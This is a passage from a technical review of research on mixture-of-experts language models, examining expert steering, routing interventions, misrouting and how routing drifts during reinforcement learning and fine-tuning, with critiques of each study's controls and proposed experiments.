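The paper presents this as evidence that the experts work across domains. However, none of the scores differs from the unsteered result by more than three questions, and biology has only 19 questions. The experts chosen on biology lowered the biology score.

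The identity of the experts is a little more informative. In DeepSeek-R1, one of the two mathematics experts ranks second for chemistry and the other fifth, but neither is in the top five for biology. In Qwen3-235B, the two experts that the researchers amplified for mathematics aren't in the top five for any of the sciences. So the experts vary by subject even when they are selected by their response to the same formatting marker. The study didn't test code.

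### Steering towards a subject

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for experts in a subject rather than in a kind of thinking. Their method, DSMoE, first estimates how strongly each token in a set of questions affects the model's loss. It calls the most influential tokens "domain-specific", usually between 15% and 50% of them, and the rest "common". It then scores each expert e for domain D:

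score = P(e | D) × [ P(specific | e) − P(common | e) ]

The first factor is how often the expert runs in the domain. The bracket is the share of domain-specific tokens among those the expert receives, minus the share of common tokens. If an expert runs on 20% of tokens in mathematics questions, and 60% of those are domain-specific and 40% are common, its score is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04.

This score doesn't compare the subject with any other, so an expert that handles the most influential tokens in every kind of text could count as a domain expert in all of them. The score can also favour experts that rarely run. If 30% of tokens are domain-specific, the bracketed term is −0.4 for an expert with a typical mix of tokens. That expert scores −0.05 if it runs on 12.5% of tokens, but −0.0012, which ranks higher, if it runs on 0.3%.

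Something like this may have happened in gpt-oss-20b, where the average expert runs on 12.5% of tokens. The average activation frequency of the 20 experts chosen for mathematics rose from 0.003 before steering to 0.101 afterwards. If these figures are shares of tokens, the router had sent almost no mathematics tokens to the supposed mathematics experts before steering.

Steering multiplies the chosen experts' router weights by a constant. Do and colleagues first tripled the weight of a single expert in each of ten models and tested the models on a tenth of the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. Accuracy rose in all ten, with relative gains of 3% to 45%. They then steered 20 to 90 experts in four models and measured average accuracy in mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry.

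| Model | Original | RICE | Fine-tuned | DSMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 66.9% | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.4% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.8% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

DSMoE's large gain in gpt-oss-120b is less impressive beside the other methods' results. In chemistry, DSMoE raised the model's accuracy from 50.2% to 79.2%, but RICE raised it to 78.0% and fine-tuning to 79.8%. Three such different interventions are unlikely to have all worked by activating the same dormant chemistry experts. The original score may have been low for a more ordinary reason, such as unfinished or wrongly formatted answers.

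The paper compares DSMoE with these alternatives but not with steering towards random experts, which would be the most important control. It matters because small gains can apparently come from either raising or lowering the chosen experts' weights. On biology questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 76.4% without steering, 78.7% when the researchers multiplied those weights by five, and 77.0% when they multiplied them by 0.1, which should weaken the same experts.

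Do and colleagues then applied the same experts and settings to GPQA-Diamond and, for two models, to AIME. Average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose by 5 to 7 points in three of the models and by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b. This is better evidence that the gains aren't an accident of one benchmark. Do and colleagues call these tests "non-target domains", but the tests cover the same subjects, so experts chosen on biology are always tested on biology questions. The experts are specific to a subject only if they help more in that subject than in others. Without that comparison, the results are equally compatible with experts that help in every subject.

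### Swapping routes between correct and faulty solutions

Du and colleagues asked whether routing determines what a model concludes when it checks a step. They took 290 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, identical up to a step that is correct in one and wrong in the other. A model reads a solution up to that step and judges the step correct or incorrect. Its preference is the margin

M = log p("incorrect") − log p("correct")

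with each log-probability averaged over the tokens of the word. The researchers then rerun the model on the same text but replace some of its internal values with values recorded on another solution. They call the solution that supplies the values the donor and the one that the model is judging the receiver.

Their first measure, T, shows whether swapping values within a pair moves each judgement towards the donor's label:

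T = ½ [ (change in M for the correct step) − (change in M for the faulty step) ]

T can be positive even if the donor's correctness has no influence. Suppose the margin is −1 for the correct step and +1 for the faulty one, and the swap disturbs the model so much that both margins become 0 and it no longer distinguishes the two steps. The changes are then +1 and −1, so T = ½ (1 + 1) = 1.

The second measure, D, keeps the receiver fixed and compares two donors, a correct and a faulty step from another problem:

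D = M(values from a faulty step) − M(values from a correct step)

In the example, both donors would leave the receiver's margin at 0, so D would be 0. A positive D means values from a faulty step make the model more likely to reject the step it is reading.

Du and colleagues trained probes on the router's scores in eight checkpoints, and the probes distinguished correct from faulty steps with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. Replacing the scores in every layer across the whole step with those from a donor step gave a positive T in all nine checkpoints. It reversed the verdict in 6% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of the same size. But the effect rarely depended on whether the donor step was correct.

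| Part replaced | Coverage | Checkpoints with a clearly positive D |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | One layer, last token of the step | 0 of 9 |
| Router scores | All layers, whole step | 1 of 9 |
| Experts' output | One layer, last token of the step | 5 of 9 |
| Hidden state | One layer, last token of the step | 8 of 9 |

The one positive result for routing was in gpt-oss-20b, where D was 0.07, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12. If none of the nine separate tests had a real effect, at least one interval would still lie entirely above zero about 20% of the time. In six checkpoints, the data rule out a D larger than 15% of T. In Gemma 4, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.45, so a substantial effect remains possible.

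The result for hidden states shows that D can detect dependence on correctness, but it isn't a clean measure of it, because correct and faulty steps also differ in wording. Du and colleagues tested for one such difference. In six of the eight checkpoints they could test, the effect was larger than that difference would explain.

In five checkpoints, the experts' output carried some information about correctness that affected the verdict, though the choice of experts in the same layer did not. This is possible because experts also receive the blind part of the hidden state, which doesn't affect the router's scores.

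Some experts could therefore still be checking steps when D is zero. If the same experts checked every step, right or wrong, swapping the routing between right and wrong steps would make no difference. The experiment does show that a property can be easy to read from routing but have little influence through it. The same could be true of the reasoning steps in *Routes of Reasoning*, where the main evidence also comes from probes and selection frequencies. The task also differs from reasoning models checking their own work, because each model judged someone else's solution on request, always in mathematics.

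### Comparing the chosen route with its alternatives

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that the router picks experts suited to the token. They took correct solutions that a model had written. At each token, in one layer at a time, they compared the router's selection with 32 others of the same size, sampled from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They scored each selection by the probability that the model then gave to the next token in the solution.

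They grouped the tokens by the average probability that the sampled selections gave each one. The figures are for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult mathematics problems.

| Average probability | Share of tokens | Router's selection | Best selection | Router's selection ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
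| Up to 0.5 | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

For most tokens, the choice of experts hardly matters. For the hardest 7%, which Yoon and colleagues call "fragile", some other selection would have raised the probability of the next token by 20 points on average. Among 33 selections, the router's ranked first only 0.8% of the time, compared with the 3% expected by chance. Yoon and colleagues found similar gaps in the first and middle layers, in science questions and in three other models.

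The paper's conclusion that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens goes too far. The best of 33 selections, picked after seeing the answer, will always look good, partly by luck. On the same fragile tokens, the router's selection was among the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly above the 30.3% expected by chance. It rarely comes first, possibly because the sampled selections include lower-scoring experts and vary more, so they fill both ends of the ranking. In OLMoE, the router's selection gave fragile tokens an average probability of 57.3%, while the sampled selections averaged at most 50% by definition. Fragile tokens also often have several good alternatives, so a selection that favours the token in the recorded solution isn't necessarily better for reasoning.

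Yoon and colleagues also explain why a router might miss better choices. If C is the loss on the next token, h the layer's output, Eⱼ the output of expert j and gⱼ its weight, then the effect of the expert's score on the loss is

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ − h) if expert j ran, and 0 if it didn't

For each token, training raises a selected expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. It does not test how the unselected experts would have done on that token. Load balancing can bring neglected experts into use, but it depends on overall usage, not on which expert would have helped with a particular token.

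To test whether the router could make better choices, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the router in the last layer, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, using about 2,000 correct solutions. On difficult tokens, training raised the scores of experts in the best sampled selection and lowered the scores of those in the router's current selection. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then did slightly better on AIME and HMMT problems for most numbers of attempts. The researchers describe this as a "minimal existence check" rather than a way to improve models.

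It is unclear how the update helped. On the original solutions, the new router's selection ranked first for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of those tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The set of fragile tokens also changed slightly, which may account for some of the drop.

This work suggests how a domain gate on reasoning could persist without serving any purpose. If the router never selects an expert on code, ordinary training provides no direct evidence that the expert would help there. Researchers could also use the method to test for such a gate. On tokens where a model is checking a program, they could compare selections that include mathematics-checking experts with selections that don't. They would have to add those experts to the pool, because the 32 highest-scoring experts might not include them.

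### The missing test

*Routes of Reasoning* shows that the experts associated with a step in mathematics overlap with those associated with the same step in code, but none of these five studies compares the effects of disabling the two sets. To do so, researchers could identify the experts associated with checking separately in each subject, disable each set while the model works on programs, and count how many planted bugs it still catches. For comparison, they should also disable a third set of experts that run equally often but have no association with checking. The numbers in this table are invented to show the possible outcomes.

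| Experts disabled during code checks | Bugs caught if reasoning is shared | Bugs caught if it is domain-gated or parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Equally used, not associated with checking | 58% | 58% |
| Chosen on code | 40% | 40% |
| Chosen on mathematics | 42% | 57% |

A simple summary is the damage from the mathematics set divided by the damage from the code set, both relative to the equally used experts. This ratio is (58 − 42) / (58 − 40), or 0.89, in the shared case and (58 − 57) / (58 − 40), or 0.06, in the other case.

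Wang and colleagues have most of what the test requires: labelled traces for mathematics and code from Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert rankings for both, and a rule for disabling experts. But the mathematics and code rankings for reflection share at least six of their top ten experts in layer 12, so disabling the whole mathematics set would also disable most of the code set. Disabling the shared, mathematics-only and code-only experts separately would be more informative. If code checks suffer only when the code-only group is disabled, the shared experts may respond to "Wait" in both subjects without contributing to the check.

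The choice of label matters too. Suppressing reflection experts left the model's rounds of checking intact, probably because the labels count most of a check as planning and execution. Comparing recalculations with first-time calculations in each subject would be a better way to find the experts involved in checking. Tests that suppress those experts should measure whether the model finds the bug, since a shorter trace can mean either that it checked less or that it stopped repeating itself. If suppression harms writing new functions as much as checking them, the experts probably contribute to programming in general.

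## How routing changes after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes what a model writes, so its routing log changes even if the model would still send any given sentence to the same experts. For example, a model that learns to double-check its answers will use its checking experts more often because its rollouts contain more checks. To find out whether training changed the routing itself, researchers have to run the old and new models on the same text.

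### Separating the text from the routing

Let R_old(T_new) be an expert's selection frequency when the original model processes text that the trained model wrote, and define the other combinations in the same way. The total change is

R_new(T_new) − R_old(T_old) = [R_new(T_new) − R_old(T_new)] + [R_old(T_new) − R_old(T_old)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same text, so it measures a change in routing. The second compares two texts in the same model, so it measures only the effect of the change in writing.

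In a constructed example, the original model runs an expert on 40% of checking tokens and 10% of all others. Training raises the share of checking tokens in the model's text from 20% to 40%, and the trained model runs the expert on 50% of checking tokens and still 10% of others. The expert's overall use rises from 16% to 26% of tokens. The original model would run the expert on 22% of tokens in the new text, so 6 percentage points of the rise come from the change in text and 4 from the change in routing. On the old text, the routing change would add only 2 points, because that text contains fewer checking tokens. Comparing each type of reasoning step separately removes this dependence on the text, since the expert's use on checking tokens rises by 10 points in either text.

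The text could well have a large effect on routing, because a model trained with reinforcement learning is in effect a new writer. When one model processed solutions by many different models, the model that wrote a solution affected routing about as much as the problem being solved.

A change in routing can itself have two sources. For a given token and layer, the change in the router's scores is

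W_new h_new − W_old h_old = (W_new − W_old) h_new + W_old (h_new − h_old)

The first term comes from changes in the router matrix, and the second from changes in the hidden state. Freezing the routers during training removes only the first term, so training can still change how the model routes the same text.

### The noise floor

A model can route the same text in two ways even when the model itself hasn't changed. Developers usually generate rollouts with software built for fast generation, such as SGLang, and calculate training updates with different software, such as Megatron. Both use the same formulas but may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, gives the example of a token sent to experts 2 and 7 during generation and to experts 2 and 8 during training.

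Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs between inference and training software. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron with the same weights. About 10% of routers selected a different set of experts, and 94% of tokens had a different set in at least one layer. On average, the selection differed in about 6 of a token's 48 routers.

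These figures count mismatched routers, not mismatched experts. Each router selects eight experts, so if a mismatched router typically swaps only one of them, between 1% and 2% of all selections differ. This is the noise floor for this model and software, so a study that logged routing with one program before training and with the other afterwards would find a change of this size even if training had not changed the routing.

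The floor will vary with the set-up. Some training systems generate text at lower numerical precision than they use for training, which should increase the mismatch. Even a single program can give different results for the same text, because it may use a different calculation routine when it processes more requests at once. The simplest safeguard is to run the original model twice on the same text, under the same conditions as the planned comparison, and count how many selections change.

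Routing seems to account for most of the extra mismatch between SGLang and Megatron in mixture-of-experts models. Ma and colleagues estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two programs' token probabilities at 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. When they made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had selected, the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.00075, closing nearly 90% of the gap between the two models. This is only a rough estimate of routing's share, because the models differ in more than their experts.

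A mismatch in routing doesn't always harm training. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that the same correction reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that rewards followed the same course with and without the correction.

### How far one update moves the routing

Much of the evidence on changes in routing comes from attempts to stop training from collapsing. Developers usually divide a batch of rollouts into several parts and update the model after each one. By the last part, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, corrects for this with a ratio for every token:

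w = p_new(token) / p_old(token)

If an update causes a different expert to run, a token's probability may change sharply even though the model's weights have barely changed. For example, if the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.5.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts selected for the same rollout changed after each update. Because the text stays fixed, this figure measures router drift, where the router sends the same text to different experts as training proceeds.

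This 10% and the 10% from Ma and colleagues are in different units. The model makes 384 selections per token, so 10% of selected experts is about 38. The software mismatch affects about 6 routers per token, or 6 selections if each router swaps one expert. Drift from a single update therefore seems to be several times the noise floor. The comparison is approximate because Zheng, Liu and colleagues don't report a noise floor for their own set-up or describe how they measured the drift.

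The GSPO algorithm replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean, which gives one ratio for the whole response. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 0.5, the geometric mean is about 0.993. A few routing changes therefore have little effect on the update. GSPO doesn't prevent router drift, but it makes training less sensitive to it.

Drift also doesn't always cause a collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model that collapsed at step 10. A later GRPO run on the same model stayed healthy for all 50 steps.

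None of this shows how far routing moves over a whole training run. If each update changed a random 10% of selections and none ever changed back, only about 35% of the original selections would remain after ten updates (0.9¹⁰). But the experts that change are probably those near the cut-off, and the same ones could swap back and forth many times, leaving routing almost where it began.

In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics and found that a steadily rising share of tokens were routed the same way as in the previous version of the model. They interpret this as the routing settling down. They compared each version only with the one just before it, so the result doesn't show how far the routing moved from that of the original model.

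### Freezing, replaying and filtering

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to stabilise training by stopping router drift. They tested freezing the routers, copying the old model's router scores, and reusing only its list of selected experts. None of these made training satisfactorily stable. They conclude that rigid control doesn't work and that the routers need some freedom to adapt.

However, they ran this test on a model with only 385 million parameters, pre-trained on a number puzzle. It runs one of eight experts per token, so any change in selection replaces the layer's entire expert output. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight experts per token, so one swap usually leaves the other seven in place. On that larger model, Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO needed routing replay, which reuses the old model's selections, to converge normally.

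Zhang, Wu and colleagues' own method, RSPO, leaves the routers free but gives less influence to tokens whose routing has shifted. It measures the shift with

γ = exp(−average |log r_new − log r_old|)

where r is the router's probability for an expert that the old model selected, and the average covers those experts in all layers. If every such probability fell from 0.30 to 0.24, γ would be 0.80. This measure detects changes in the scores even when the same experts still run, which a log of selections would miss. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 77.1 after training with RSPO, 76.4 with GSPO and 71.5 with GRPO, compared with 74.2 before training. The gain over GSPO is small, so the clearest result is that GRPO made the model worse.

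Routing replay has a cost that Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain by splitting a token's ratio into two factors:

p_new(token | E_new) / q_old(token | E_gen) = [p_old(token | E_old) / q_old(token | E_gen)] × [p_new(token | E_new) / p_old(token | E_old)]

Here p is the probability in the training software, q is the probability in the generation software, and each E is the set of experts that ran. The first factor measures the mismatch between the two programs, and the second measures the effect of the updates. Replay makes the sets of experts the same, which brings both factors closer to 1. But training then improves the model's behaviour with the old experts, rather than with those the router would now select.

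In the four-expert example with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, experts 1 and 2 ran during generation. If an update then raises expert 3's score to 1.1, the model would choose experts 1 and 3. Replay still runs experts 1 and 2, so expert 3 is not trained on this token. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out the gradients for this case and argues that replay therefore biases training.

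Whether the bias matters seems to depend on how stale the rollouts are. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that when they made one update per batch, training was most stable without replay. With several updates per batch, they needed both replay and a limit on update size.

Jin and colleagues avoid replay by discarding the responses with the most drift. For each response and layer, they calculate

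d = ½ Σᵢ |uᵢ(generation) − uᵢ(training)|

where uᵢ is the share of the response's selections that go to expert i. They average d over all layers and drop the 8% of responses with the highest scores, comparing only responses of similar length. They combined this with truncated importance sampling, which caps large token ratios. The table shows the best accuracy that Qwen3-30B-A3B reached on AIME 2025 when they trained it on mathematics.

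| Updates per batch of rollouts | GRPO | With replay | With capped ratios | With capped ratios and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 65.4% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| 16 | 40.0% | 48.7% | 62.9% | 67.2% |

Filtering helped more as the rollouts became staler, as one would expect if drift were harmful. But the study doesn't compare filtering with discarding a random 8% of responses, or the 8% whose token probabilities changed most. Without such a control, the gain doesn't show that the routing measure picked the right responses to discard.

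The drift score can also miss changes in routing, because it adds up expert use over a whole response. Suppose expert 1 handles the equations in a solution and expert 2 handles the explanations, and each handles the same number of tokens. If the two experts swapped roles, d would be zero even though all those tokens had changed experts.

Replay doesn't keep a model's routing constant throughout training, because the updated router selects the experts when the model generates the next batch. Routing could therefore still change a lot by the end of training.

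### Routing before and after a full training run

*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of routing before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with several methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning and a new method, MoEvolve, and compared how evenly the resulting models used their experts.

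MoEvolve starts with a copy of the model that runs all 128 experts in each layer instead of eight. The copy performs badly at first because its experts were not trained to run all at once. MoEvolve trains the copy to imitate the original model, improves it with reinforcement learning, and then trains the original eight-expert model to imitate the improved copy.

They measure evenness by the entropy of expert use, divided by its largest possible value:

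evenness = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log N

This measure is 1 if all N experts are used equally and 0 if only one is used. Another measure is the number of unused slots, which are experts the router never selects. The model has 6,144 slots across its 48 layers.

| | Original model | After MoEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness | 0.848 | 0.837 |
| Unused slots | 0.44% (27) | 0.72% (44) |
| Load on the busiest slot, relative to equal use | 11.8 times | 10.7 times |
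| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | 37.6% | 59.8% |

An evenness of 0.848 corresponds to equal use of about 61 of the 128 experts, and 0.837 to about 58. So the model's accuracy rose by 22 points with almost no change in how widely it spread tokens across experts. All the training methods concentrated routing at least somewhat. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrated it most and left several times as many slots unused as the original model, but raised accuracy only to 53.3%.

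The study gives some support for the conclusion that reinforcement learning narrows a model to a few mathematics experts, but it doesn't fully separate changes in routing from changes in the text. Chen, Bai and colleagues compared the original model and the MoEvolve model on "the same mathematics benchmark decoding traces", which could mean identical text or each model's own answers to the same problems. If the models wrote their own answers, some of the newly unused experts may just handle phrases that the trained model no longer writes. This is more plausible because reinforcement learning also changed the length of the answers.

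MoEvolve's small effect on routing may also be due to its last stage, which penalises the model for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The ordinary reinforcement learning used no such penalty. The penalty doesn't act on routing directly, but a model whose output stays closer to the original's will probably stay closer in its routing too. Adding a similar penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning would test whether the penalty explains the difference.

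Stable expert use doesn't mean that the experts keep doing the same work, as Zhou and colleagues' results from pre-training showed. Chen, Bai and colleagues have related evidence from the stage that repairs the 128-expert copy. When they updated only the routers, training collapsed. Updating only the experts gave 33.3% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% when they updated everything. But every expert runs in this copy, and the router only sets how much each one contributes, so these results are weak evidence about the choice of experts.

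The study does not show whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning more or less divided by subject, because an expert that receives no tokens on mathematics benchmarks may be used constantly on code. The researchers also turned off Qwen's thinking mode, as did Jin and colleagues, so neither study shows what happens to routing when reasoning models deliberate at length.

### What supervised fine-tuning adds

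In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But they measured routing more carefully than the reinforcement learning studies did. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out text and compared the selected experts token by token, so differences in what the models write don't affect their figures.

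They tested whether it helps to keep a model's routing close to what it was before fine-tuning. Their method first averages the original router's probabilities over all the tokens of a training example, separately for the question and the answer. During training, it adds a bias to the scores of the current router:

biasᵢ = β (log πᵢ − average of log πⱼ over all experts)

where πᵢ is the original average for expert i, kept within fixed limits, and β sets the strength. If four experts had averages of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the biases with β = 1 would be about 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. Experts that the original model favoured get a small advantage, but the current token can still override it. Lee and colleagues call this soft anchoring, and they remove the bias when they test the model.

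The table gives the results for Moonlight-16B-A3B after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of either mathematics or code. Load balancing here means bringing back the balancing loss from pre-training.

| Fine-tuned on | Method | Accuracy in that domain | Accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No anchoring | 29.44% | 15.65% |
| Mathematics | Load balancing | 31.91% | 14.97% |
| Mathematics | Soft anchoring | 45.77% | 19.53% |
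| Code | No anchoring | 28.34% | 35.83% |
| Code | Load balancing | 30.73% | 35.56% |
| Code | Soft anchoring | 41.37% | 38.70% |

Three other ways of keeping the router near its starting point worked about as well, including penalising changes to its weights. Hard enforcement, which sent every token of a question or answer to the same few experts the original model had used most for that passage, sharply reduced accuracy. The model still kept the original pattern of which experts tend to run together, so Lee and colleagues conclude that this pattern doesn't itself cause the gains. Accuracy may also have fallen because hard enforcement prevents different tokens within an answer from going to different experts. An expert for planning and an expert for checking would each have to run on every token or on none.

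Soft anchoring also beat load balancing on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, but Lee and colleagues report that its advantage over fine-tuning without anchoring varied between models, so the 16-point gain on Moonlight may not be typical.

Their measurements also show why expert load is a poor guide to changes in routing. All the methods they compared left the overall use of each expert in a similar range, but they differed in how often tokens still went to their original experts. Soft anchoring preserved more of these choices than load balancing did. The small changes in evenness that Chen, Bai and colleagues report could therefore hide much larger changes in which experts tokens go to.

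Before any fine-tuning, Moonlight routed mathematics and code very differently, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite routed them almost the same way. The two models have the same number and size of experts and run the same number per token, so these can't explain the difference. But they score and balance their experts differently, with a sigmoid and bias correction in Moonlight and softmax in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base also clearly separated the two domains, but Lee and colleagues used a different measure for it, so they don't rank it against the other two.

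A study comparing routing before and after reinforcement learning therefore needs more than one model. If DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routing were similar across domains after training, that could be just because it differed little between them beforehand.

### How training on mathematics could change routing on code

None of the results above comes from training a model in one domain and measuring its routing in another. The drift figures come from mathematics or from mixed training; Chen, Bai and colleagues report expert load only on mathematics; and Lee and colleagues measure routing on text from the same collection as the training data. The results therefore don't show whether training on mathematics alone changes which experts run during checks in code. The shared and domain-gated accounts of reasoning make different predictions about this.

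Such a change is possible in principle. The expert constructed earlier runs only above a score of 1.5, and scores 2 on mathematics checks but 1 on code checks. If training on mathematics strengthened its response to checking from 1 to 1.6, its score on code checks would rise to 1.6 and it would start to run on them, even with no code examples in the training data. This depends on the hidden state carrying the same checking signal in both domains.

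If the signals differ, training on mathematics would not lead the expert to respond to code. Training on code might not help either if the router never selects the expert for code. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that could avoid this problem. It keeps some of the router's highest-scoring experts, adds others during rollouts, and replays the same selections during training. An expert that normally never runs on code would then sometimes do so, and training could reinforce that expert if the resulting program passed its tests.

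A suitable experiment would train a model on mathematics alone and then run the original and trained models on the same solutions to programming problems, with the checking steps labelled. The original model should write the solutions, since text from the trained model might already contain more mathematical phrasing. For each expert associated with checking in mathematics, the relevant quantity is

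gate opening = (change in frequency during code checks) − (change in frequency during other code steps)

Subtracting the change in an expert's frequency during other steps from its change during code checks removes any general rise in the expert's use. In an invented example, the frequency rises from 0.20 to 0.38 during code checks and from 0.20 to 0.23 during other steps, so the difference is 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15. A researcher would still need to show that this difference exceeds the noise floor and the drift that any training causes. To estimate that drift, the researcher could train a second model for as many steps with rewards unrelated to correctness.

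Chen, Bai and colleagues trained separate versions of four models on mathematics, code and science, but tested each version only on its own domain. Running all the versions on one fixed set of texts would give the crossed comparison without any new training. Lee and colleagues' token-by-token overlap would be a better measure for this comparison than expert load, and researchers should save the router's scores as well as its selections.

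The experiment should also record how well the model finds bugs before and after training. If the model improves while its routing on code stays the same, training may have improved experts that code already used, as shared reasoning predicts, or it may have changed attention. Restoring only the mathematics-checking experts to their original weights would help separate these explanations. If the improvement disappears, it was in those experts.
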